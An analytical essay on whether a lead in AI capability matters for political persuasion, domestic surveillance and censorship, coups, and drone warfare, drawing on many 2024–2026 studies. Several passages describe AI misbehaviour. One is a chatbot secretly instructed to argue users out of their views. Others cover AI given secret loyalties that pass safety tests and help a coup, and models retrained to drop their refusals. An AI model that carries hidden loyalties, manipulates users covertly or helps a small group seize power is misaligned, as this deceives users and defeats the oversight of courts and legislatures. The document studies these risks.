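In direct comparisons, neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, although the curve puts a 300-billion-parameter model 4.7 points above a 7-billion one. The curve is probably steep mainly because the smallest models often wrote nonsense. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one mark for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged two marks or fewer persuaded nobody, and the largest models already had full marks.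 Once the analysis accounted for these marks, model size no longer had a significant effect on persuasion.

That looks like a threshold that a small model can pass. But the researchers did not plan this part of the analysis in advance, and they warn that something else about larger models could explain the pattern.

### Conversations: training and instructions matter more than size

A more capable model might have more of an advantage in conversation, where people can argue back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written, and the difference was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5.

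| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much training compute | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open-weight Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

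The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but OpenAI gave them different further training. That difference in training affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in compute was projected to. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

On these figures, a persuader seems to lose very little by lagging in scale. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as assumed earlier, a follower six months behind loses about 0.6 points and one two years behind loses about 2.2. A follower may also have worse training methods, which would widen the gap.

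Developers can cheaply make a small model more persuasive, however. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations, using measured changes in people's opinions, to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen replies and the scoring model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the leading closed models.

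The small model relied on a large one, because the scorer was a version of GPT-4o. A follower today could probably build a scorer from an open-weight model, since several are now more capable than GPT-4o was, but the follower would still need tens of thousands of conversations with measured results.

The most persuasive models and instructions were generally those that produced the most checkable claims, but the extra claims were more often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lying didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because a Llama model told to invent information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

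### Do the newer models break the pattern?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, between October 2025 and May 2026. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by about 8 points, while the AI models moved them by about 13.

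The models won mainly by writing more. They produced replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A follower's model can also write long replies quickly, so the leader's model gains no advantage over it this way.

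The 13 points are also not far above the 11.8 that GPT-4o achieved in the Science study, although the issues were different. The gain is modest for a period in which models became much better at programming and mathematics.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) disagree. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. In their August 2025 experiment, conversations with four models raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 19 to 22 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study with Claude 3.5 had found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertising, so there has probably been some improvement.

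But general capability is a poor guide to how the models ranked. Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, although its developer reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult expert exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, came second to Claude Sonnet 4. The instruction to use facts, which had worked so well in the Science study, lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. A campaign may therefore gain more from testing its instructions than from switching to a more capable model.

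*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also points the other way, finding a strong positive correlation between general capability and success at persuasion. This means better models tend to persuade more, but it doesn't show how much more, so the gains could still shrink as capability rises.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of a leading model with a follower. In a paid survey, one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions on a universal basic income by 0.82 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), compared with 0.56 for the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Chance could account for part of that gap. If the full gap is real, the better model was about 1.5 times as persuasive, a larger advantage than the scaling curves suggest. A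 campaign using DeepSeek could make up the difference by talking to about 46% more people.

Overall, scaling up a model still seems to add little persuasiveness, but some companies' models are clearly more persuasive than others. Nobody has published a comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026.

### From changed opinions to political power

A campaign's total influence depends on how many people it reaches, how far it moves each of them and how long the change lasts. Paid surveys hold the number of people reached constant, because every participant has agreed to have the conversation.

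Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other users had the ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that was roughly a 1-point change in support compared with 21 points.

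Four in ten targeted users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did barely changed their views, probably because a passing mention persuades much less than a long discussion. Targeted users were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the hidden campaign, whereas Claude was at most about 1.5 times as effective as DeepSeek. A campaign would therefore gain far more from getting people to have an open conversation than from using a better model.

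Campaigns have to pay to reach voters whichever model they use. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and others that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A rival with no AI could persuade as many voters by spending 1.3 to 2.1 times as much, and a rival with a slightly weaker model would need much less extra money.

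The effects also fade. In the Science study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. So a campaign has to reach people shortly before the vote or contact them repeatedly.

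A better model might matter more for changing people's actions than their opinions. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Earlier experiments with real petitions and donations, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), suggest that a model's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Most of the evidence on model size concerns opinions, so nobody knows whether a larger model adds as little when the goal is to increase turnout or donations.

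Opponents can use AI too. Researchers randomly assigned voters in the American, Canadian and Polish elections to chatbots that promoted one side or the other, and both kinds persuaded voters (AIhub, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, and that a later correction could undo the increase.

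Suppose two campaigns talk to the same voters, one with a model that moves opinions 13 points and the other with a model six months behind that moves them 12.4. If the effects subtract, the campaign with the better model gains 0.6 points among those voters. If those voters are a tenth of the electorate, its gain across all voters is 0.06 points, which would decide only an extremely close election. Real effects may not subtract so neatly, and they don't cancel if one side reaches people the other can't or if a government censors its opponents.

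Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects seen in experiments have appeared in real politics. Campaigns did try AI text messages in the 2026 American midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Small effects would be hard to detect among everything else that influences an election, so the lack of evidence counts more against a large effect than a small one.

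The companies that run popular chatbots are in a better position to persuade people, because they already have their attention. Before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to chatbots for election information and that some chatbots recommended candidates. But according to Anthropic, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A company could influence more people by deciding which positions its model will argue for. That power would come from its number of users, so a rival with a slightly better model but few users wouldn't have it.

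### Could a much more capable system find new methods?

The scaling curves describe only the methods the models used in these experiments. A much more capable system might discover a better way to persuade people or to get their attention. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In 2024 the researchers expected short messages to reach a ceiling soon, but a year later they found that conversations worked 41% to 52% better than short messages. They had not yet tested weeks of friendly contact, a convincing voice, or a system that plans a whole campaign and chooses whom to approach.

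The methods researchers have tested give some reason to doubt that a better model would be much more persuasive. In the Science study, giving the model personal information about people barely helped, and instructing it to tell stories or appeal to moral values helped little compared with having it present facts. A separate experiment, described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), kept the facts the same and changed only the style of persuasion. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the results did not match the predictions of established theories. There may be a limit to how far a conversation can move people. But human researchers thought of all these methods, so they are weak evidence about what a far more capable system might invent.

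If a leader found a much better method of persuasion, its advantage might not last long. Its messages have to reach the public to work, so a competitor can collect them and train its own model to imitate them. Data on how much those messages changed people's opinions is harder to get. Hackenburg and colleagues did not release most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts that record how far each person's opinion moved could help others train persuasive models. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more of this data than a follower, even if the follower had an equally capable model.

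## Control at home: surveillance, policing and the replacement of people

A government that can't persuade its people can still watch and arrest them. It doesn't need the world's best AI for this, because the people it watches have no street camera networks, access to everyone's travel records or police of their own. If a camera system can pick a wanted person out of a crowd, police can catch that person whether or not another country's cameras are better. A government may therefore need only a fixed level of capability to control its population, whereas it often needs a lead to compete with a rival state.

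### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful evidence comes from China, whose police began buying facial recognition in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether these purchases reduced protest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020. They also searched about 3 million government contracts for deals between security agencies and makers of facial recognition, and used official registrations to count the software that 7,837 such companies produced.

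When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the effect of the purchases hard to measure, because a simple comparison of prefectures could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest.

The economists got around this by using the weather. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. Police can't control the weather, so the economists could check whether the same protest-prone weather led to less unrest where police already had more AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, they found roughly

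effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is 0 for a prefecture whose police had bought an average amount of AI and 1 for a prefecture one standard deviation above average. The effect falls from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by more than half, but cameras without the AI did not suppress unrest.

Facial recognition bought by bodies such as public banks, hospitals and schools had no significant effect, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities simply have both more technology and less protest. But the purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random, so police who bought a lot of AI may also have recruited more informants. The result was also only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

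The companies gained too. A company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest. Some of the new software was for commercial customers such as shops. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Control at home can therefore help a country's industry compete abroad, although the study measures the number of products more than their quality.

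China was already a leader in facial recognition, so this study can't show whether a second-best system would have worked. Exports are better evidence, because most of the buyers weren't leaders in the technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, between sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215.

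Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China. In years of unrest they bought more of it from China, but not more of other advanced technologies such as robots. Their political institutions tended to weaken around the same time. The technology may not have caused this, since a ruler who wants more control would probably both buy cameras and weaken the courts.

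China's share of the deals was only about 15%, so a government that China turned away could try other suppliers. The count includes small deals and private customers, but it suggests that a ruler can buy enough capability for surveillance without having an AI industry.

### Language models in police stations and courts

Facial recognition finds people the police are already looking for. Minxin Pei, a political scientist, told the Financial Times that China's older system was poor at understanding the intentions of anyone not already under explicit surveillance. According to *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), police are now adding language models. An officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage, whereas the old system needed a picture to search with.

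Many of these models run on a chip inside the camera or on a small local server, so they have to be far smaller than frontier models. One town in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan, or about $760 per camera, for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour.

Larger models help with paperwork. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024, 89 courts, prosecutors' offices and other judicial bodies were using a language model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average in that period. In February 2025, Hangzhou added DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. In Anhui province, an AI system reportedly cut the time prosecutors needed to review cases by 50% to 70%.

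Censorship is harder to automate. AI scans and deletes most of the banned material, but people still judge satire, coded language and topics that have only just become sensitive. Ryan and colleagues cite a count of more than 3,000 companies supplying human censors in 2025. People trying to evade censorship keep inventing new wordplay, so the capability that censors need keeps rising. DeepSeek and most other commercial models aren't good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor them well, so the Chinese state is paying for specialised models.

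Developers can partly make up for a model's weakness by training it on examples of the task. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked collection of 133,000 items for teaching models to sort sensitive content into 38 categories. A censor with that collection may get better results from an ordinary model than a foreign company without it could get from a stronger one.

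OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. According to OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, the same user later asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo calling such operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". An organisation with those resources can evidently do without the best model's help, though perhaps with worse results.

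Much of the evidence about policing comes from companies selling these systems and officials who want to look modern. The New York Times' *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reported from a Chinese police technology fair that it was hard to tell how many of the advertised systems worked. Officials' purchases are better evidence of what they want than of what the systems can do.

### Accuracy, staff and money

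Surveillance can also fail because nobody has time to act on it. Suppose cameras check each of a city's 10 million people once a day, looking for 100 wanted people. They recognise 90 of the 100 but also raise false alarms, and the police can follow up only 1,000 alarms a day, which they pick at random. (All these figures are assumptions.)

| Innocent people who set off an alarm | Alarms per day | Wanted people found per day |
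|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,100 | 83 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 190 | 90 |

The first two improvements turn a nearly useless system into one that finds most of the people the police are looking for. The last improvement is also tenfold but finds only seven more people, so a police force with the third system would gain little from the fourth except time. More officers can also make up for lower accuracy. With ten times as many, the second system would find 89 people a day.

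A ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people can use an even less accurate system. In Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, early versions of a police computer system wrongly marked some people as high risk. Officers had orders to obey its results without question, according to Ryan and colleagues. A democracy whose courts would release those people and punish the officers would need a much more accurate system before it could use one.

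Before AI, close surveillance took enormous numbers of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had many informants and about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16.4 million, or one employee for every 180 people. At that ratio, China would need about 7.8 million employees. AI can greatly reduce this number. *AI-tocracy* found that police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

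China's upgrade also depends on local budgets, since a better model won't help a district that can't pay for a cheap one. Olcott cites estimates that the first generation of equipment cost 300 billion yuan, while a dozen recent contracts came to between 1 million and 10 million yuan per district. Newer cameras can cost three times as much as older ones, so some districts keep the old cameras and replace only the servers behind them. Some local governments have paid late or not at all.

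Even good surveillance may not prevent protest. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Police later traced and visited protesters, including some who had covered their faces. But the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of the protests.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A ruler needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In 1989 the Stasi knew a great deal about its opponents, but that didn't save the East German government. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces stood back. In Moscow in August 1991, members of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

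One refusal is seldom enough. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed. What matters is whether enough people obey to do the work. If a ruler has N soldiers and police, a share s of them will obey, and each can do the work of k people with the help of machines, then the ruler can carry out a crackdown that normally needs W people when

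s × N × k ≥ W

Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers, of whom 30,000 will obey, and a crackdown normally needs 60,000. If AI and robots let each loyal soldier do the work of two, the ruler has enough. The machines don't have to replace everyone, because the ruler can rely on the most loyal people. They also don't have to be better than another country's machines.

The formula assumes that disloyal soldiers go home. If the other 70,000 fight for the opposition instead, the result depends on which side is stronger, and better AI could help decide it.

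So far, AI has done more to replace people who watch and write reports than people who use force. When the Hangzhou system recognised a fugitive in 2020, officers still had to make the arrest, which took 17 minutes. Replacing those officers would require robots that can enter buildings, control crowds and keep working under attack. Engineers would have to maintain the robots, and those engineers could also refuse.

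But AI can weaken officials' independence long before it replaces them. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the AI system recommends prosecuting must give reasons and fill in an approval form. The prosecutor can still reject the recommendation, but doing so takes more effort and leaves a record that superiors can find.

An AI system might also refuse, as ChatGPT did when asked to plan the campaign against Takaichi. If AI replaces soldiers and officials, the rules that developers build into their models could become an important limit on rulers. But a ruler can retrain an open-weight model to obey. A ruler planning something illegal might therefore prefer an obedient model that is half a year behind to a better one that refuses or reports back to its developer.

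### A small group against its own country's institutions

Sometimes the other side isn't an unarmed population. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers, and the paper describes three ways AI could change that:

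- A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader and not to the law.
- People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every safety test and later help to carry out a coup.
- A few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

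Relative capability matters a great deal in the third case because the plotters' opponents (the army, the courts, the legislature, other agencies and other companies) could all have capable AI too. If their models are nearly as good as the plotters', they can look for the plotters' hacking tools, check suspicious orders and repair the systems under attack. But they may not see the attack coming if the plotters' model is far better.

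Such a gap existed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview for months before the public could use a comparable model. Nobody has suggested that they misused it, but a group in their position that wanted to attack its own government would have had tools most of the government lacked.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to Mythos. It points out that attacks on important digital systems need fewer people and less expertise when AI does much of the work, so fewer people have to agree to a plot. It also discusses Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic shared the model with about 50 organisations. This is safer in this respect than keeping the model inside one organisation, because each can watch for misuse by the others. But it still gives a privileged group access that courts, journalists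 and smaller companies don't have.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the best systems with several independent groups, checking models for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Wider access makes leaks more likely, but supervised access for courts and legislatures would reduce the risk of a coup without giving criminals the same tools.

The main weakness of the argument is that a group able to disrupt a government may still be unable to run the country. A group that hacks the army's communications still needs people to obey it afterwards, and a lead of a few months leaves little time to build weapons or robots. In 2026, plotters with the best model would still need many human helpers. They would need far fewer if the army and civil service had already handed much of their work to AI, because whoever controlled those systems could change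 their orders without persuading anyone. An exclusive lead could therefore help a group seize power, but to keep power the group would probably also need machines that follow its orders.

### Can citizens use the same models?

If open-weight models are only half a year behind the best models, citizens might use them to restore some balance of power with the state. They could find security flaws in their own phones, translate banned news or search leaked documents. HRIC's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes more than 500 gigabytes of files from a contractor that works on China's national internet filter. A cheap model could help a few volunteers search these files, which are too many for them to read in full.

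Chinese models come with political limits. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) found that Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping and 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing. Skilled users can remove such limits from an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

The larger problem is that giving protesters the same model as the police doesn't give them camera footage, phone records or the power to arrest anyone. An equally good model makes a big difference only where institutions let people act on what they learn. In a country with independent courts, a defence lawyer with an open-weight model could find mistakes in the prosecution's evidence, and a judge could throw the case out. In Shanghai, defence lawyers don't get to see how the prosecutors' AI reaches its recommendations.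 Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so a better model for the defence would change few verdicts.

Opposition parties, newspapers and courts that still have money, staff and legal powers are in a better position. They can use AI to keep up with a government that is trying to weaken them, and they can do most of their work with models that are months behind the best. Open-weight models therefore do more to protect existing checks on power than to create new ones.

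### The same army against two opponents

A police force that gets a useful model six months late is delayed only once. After that it can search its footage, and protesters can't take that ability away by building a better model. An army six months behind a rival, by contrast, may still be six months behind after its next upgrade, because the rival has upgraded too.

Under the earlier contest formula, the same weakness affects the two cases differently. Suppose a state has a total strength of 100, an organised opposition has 10, and m is 10, so an edge in strength is fairly decisive. A worse AI model then lowers the state's strength by 10%.

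| The state's opponent | Chance of winning at full strength | Chance of winning when 10% weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Another state with a strength of 100 | 50% | 26% |
| The opposition | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| The opposition, after half the state's forces join it | 14% | 12% |

Having the weaker model cuts a state's chance of beating an equal rival almost in half, but it makes practically no difference against the state's own population unless the state's forces change sides. In that case, loyalty matters far more than the quality of the model. A ruler worried about revolt would do better to automate the least reliable units than to pay for a slightly better model.

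Control at home also gives little protection from a stronger state abroad. In March 1991, just after the Iraqi army was routed in the Gulf War, rebels took control of most of Iraq's provinces. What was left of the army defeated them within weeks. Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power for another twelve years, until an American-led invasion overthrew it in about three weeks.

Foreign governments can also supply what a population lacks. After the uprisings of 1991, American, British and French aircraft protected the Kurds in northern Iraq, and the Iraqi army withdrew from much of the region that October. A foreign government could now also offer an opposition movement its best AI model, and the ruler would face part of a rival state's strength at home.

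## Drones in Ukraine and Iran: numbers against quality

An army with weaker AI can try to make up for it with more weapons. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are a good test of this, because armies in both used enormous numbers of cheap drones, along with AI for guidance and planning.

### Small models in the air, large ones at headquarters

Many drones at the Ukrainian front are FPV (first-person-view) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by video. Jamming can cut the radio link before the drone reaches its target. With AI *terminal guidance*, software locks on to the target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres without the pilot. According to the military newsletter Trench Art, Ukrainian units began using terminal guidance on a large scale with FPV drones in 2025 and with longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

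The software runs on a small chip inside the drone, and one Ukrainian guidance module costs about $50. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, found that such software could do only the narrow tasks it was trained for, and that people had to adapt it to new conditions. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that AI still couldn't fully replace the operator. No frontier model would fit on the drone's chip, so an army whose country is six months behind the frontier loses little in guidance. Russia also uses AI to recognise targets and plan drones' routes, as Kostenko (2026) reported on the news site DSnews in October.

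Frontier models help with planning instead. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the American command in the Middle East used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. Ukraine also uses Palantir's software, which, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), combines data from satellites, drones and other sources in near real time. The American military appears not to have published a comparison with an older model, so outsiders can't tell how much the speed of its targeting in Iran depended on having one of the best models.

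### Production, prices and hits

Ukraine built 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and planned 7 million for 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Ukraine's General Staff, quoted by RBC-Ukraine (2026), expected Russia to build more than 7 million FPV drones that year. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, reported 819,737 successful, video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. That is roughly one strike for every five drones built. This ratio isn't a hit rate, because some drones drop bombs on many flights, others only carry cameras, and some of the year's output was probably still in storage.

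Breaking Defense (2025) reported that terminal guidance makes a drone three or four times as likely to hit its target. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* estimates the price of an FPV drone at around $400. A $50 guidance module therefore adds an eighth to the price and cuts the cost of each hit by roughly two-thirds. Later improvements can't match this gain. If guidance raises the hit rate from 20% to 70%, even a perfect system would add only 43% more hits.

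An army can also avoid the need for AI. Russia attached long fibre-optic cables to its drones so that radio jammers couldn't affect them. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that the cables were far more effective than AI targeting, and a Ukrainian drone operator called the AI systems "raw, unfinished tech". Both remarks probably predate the latest guidance systems, and a drone on a cable can't fly farther than its cable allows.

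Prices also matter for defence. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, gives price estimates of $35,000 and $7,000 for the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia copies. The next table compares these with Scharre's prices for American interceptors and a Ukrainian official's figure from *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

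| Interceptor | Price | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed | Compared with a $7,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times | 571 times |
| Coyote drone | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Merops drone | $15,000 | 0.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | up to $3,000 | 0.1 times | 0.4 times |

The P1-Sun, one type of Ukrainian interceptor drone, had shot down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones in 2026 by late April. Human pilots flying cheap aircraft evidently made most of the interceptions, and AI played a small part at that time. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on such drones since November.

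### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how many weapons it takes to beat better ones. The mathematician MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the derivation. Suppose a red force of R units fights a green force of G units. Each red unit destroys r green units a minute, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The two forces then shrink at the rates

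dR/dt = −gG  and  dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

Red wins if the constant is positive, because R can then never reach zero, and green wins if it is negative. A side's fighting strength is therefore its units' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force has more weapons firing and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

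If 200 simple drones, each with an effectiveness of 1, fight 100 drones that are each four times as effective, the two forces have equal strength (1 × 200² = 4 × 100² = 40,000) and destroy each other completely. With 220 simple drones, the first force has a strength of 48,400 and wins with about 92 drones (√8,400) left. In general, a side whose drones are q times less effective needs √q times as many to match its opponent.

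The law fails when units can't all engage at once. If the 200 simple drones arrive in two waves of 100, the better drones destroy both waves, with 87 left after the first and 71 after the second. The law also fails when each side fires blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding, because a larger hidden force is easier to hit. In that case, strength is proportional to numbers, not to their square.

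One-way drones, which do much of the damage in Ukraine, are another exception to the square law. The law describes weapons that survive to shoot again, but a one-way drone can attack only once. The damage is proportional to the number of drones multiplied by their hit rate, so 100 drones that are four times as accurate do as much damage as 400 simple ones.

Real battles don't follow the law closely either. MacKay reports that researchers got poor fits for the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. One analysis of many battles implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of about 0.7 instead of 2, although estimates vary enormously from battle to battle.

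| How the forces fight | Simple drones needed to match 100 that are four times as effective |
|---|---|
| All at once, with aimed fire | 200 |
| The simple drones arrive in two equal waves | 283 |
| Each drone strikes once, or both sides fire blindly | 400 |
| Strength rises with numbers to the power of 0.7 | about 720 |

Numbers can replace quality in every row, but the price ranges from twice as many drones to seven times as many.

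### RAND's four competitions

The American research organisation RAND used the square law in a January 2026 report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues). The report breaks warfare down into quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence, and considers how AI might shift the balance in each. Burdette and colleagues call it a preliminary assessment, and it relies more on simple models and historical comparisons than on new data.

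For the first competition, the RAND report described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* compares 300 excellent autonomous fighters with 950 cheap ones. Each excellent fighter is nine times as effective as a cheap one. A force's strength is the effectiveness of each aircraft multiplied by the square of their number, which gives 9 × 300² = 810,000 for the excellent force and 950² = 902,500 for the cheap one. The cheap force wins with about 304 aircraft left. The factor of nine comes from 1945, when the German Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the propeller-driven American P-51D. RAND's analysts think this is about the largest advantage a side can get over a sophisticated opponent.

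Before AI, the side with more aircraft also had to train and protect more pilots. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If the 300 excellent aircraft each cost as much as a J-20 and the 950 cheap ones each cost as much as the robotic fighter, the cheap fleet would cost about a third less.

This result holds only if the 950 aircraft fight together. If they came in two equal waves, the 300 better aircraft would win with about 200 left. Getting 950 aircraft into one battle takes fuel, runways and coordination, and an enemy can attack all of these.

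The report expects AI to help both sides hide their forces and find the enemy's. AI can find forces by combining satellite, radar and radio data, and it can hide them by directing decoys, sending false radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. RAND argues that the finder can't be sure of winning even with unlimited intelligence, partly because no known method can combine such data quickly in every case. But an army can act on a good guess, so a stronger reason is that no computer can analyse information its sensors never collected.

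RAND expects commanders to keep setting goals and leaving local units to decide how to reach them, because each level knows things the other doesn't. In cyber conflict, it expects AI eventually to help defenders by writing code with fewer flaws, although AI systems also give attackers new targets. It concludes that the American military should use AI for mass, deception, this divided command and cyber resilience. It thinks the advantage may go to the side that reorganises best, even if a rival has better algorithms.

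### Scharre on the war with Iran

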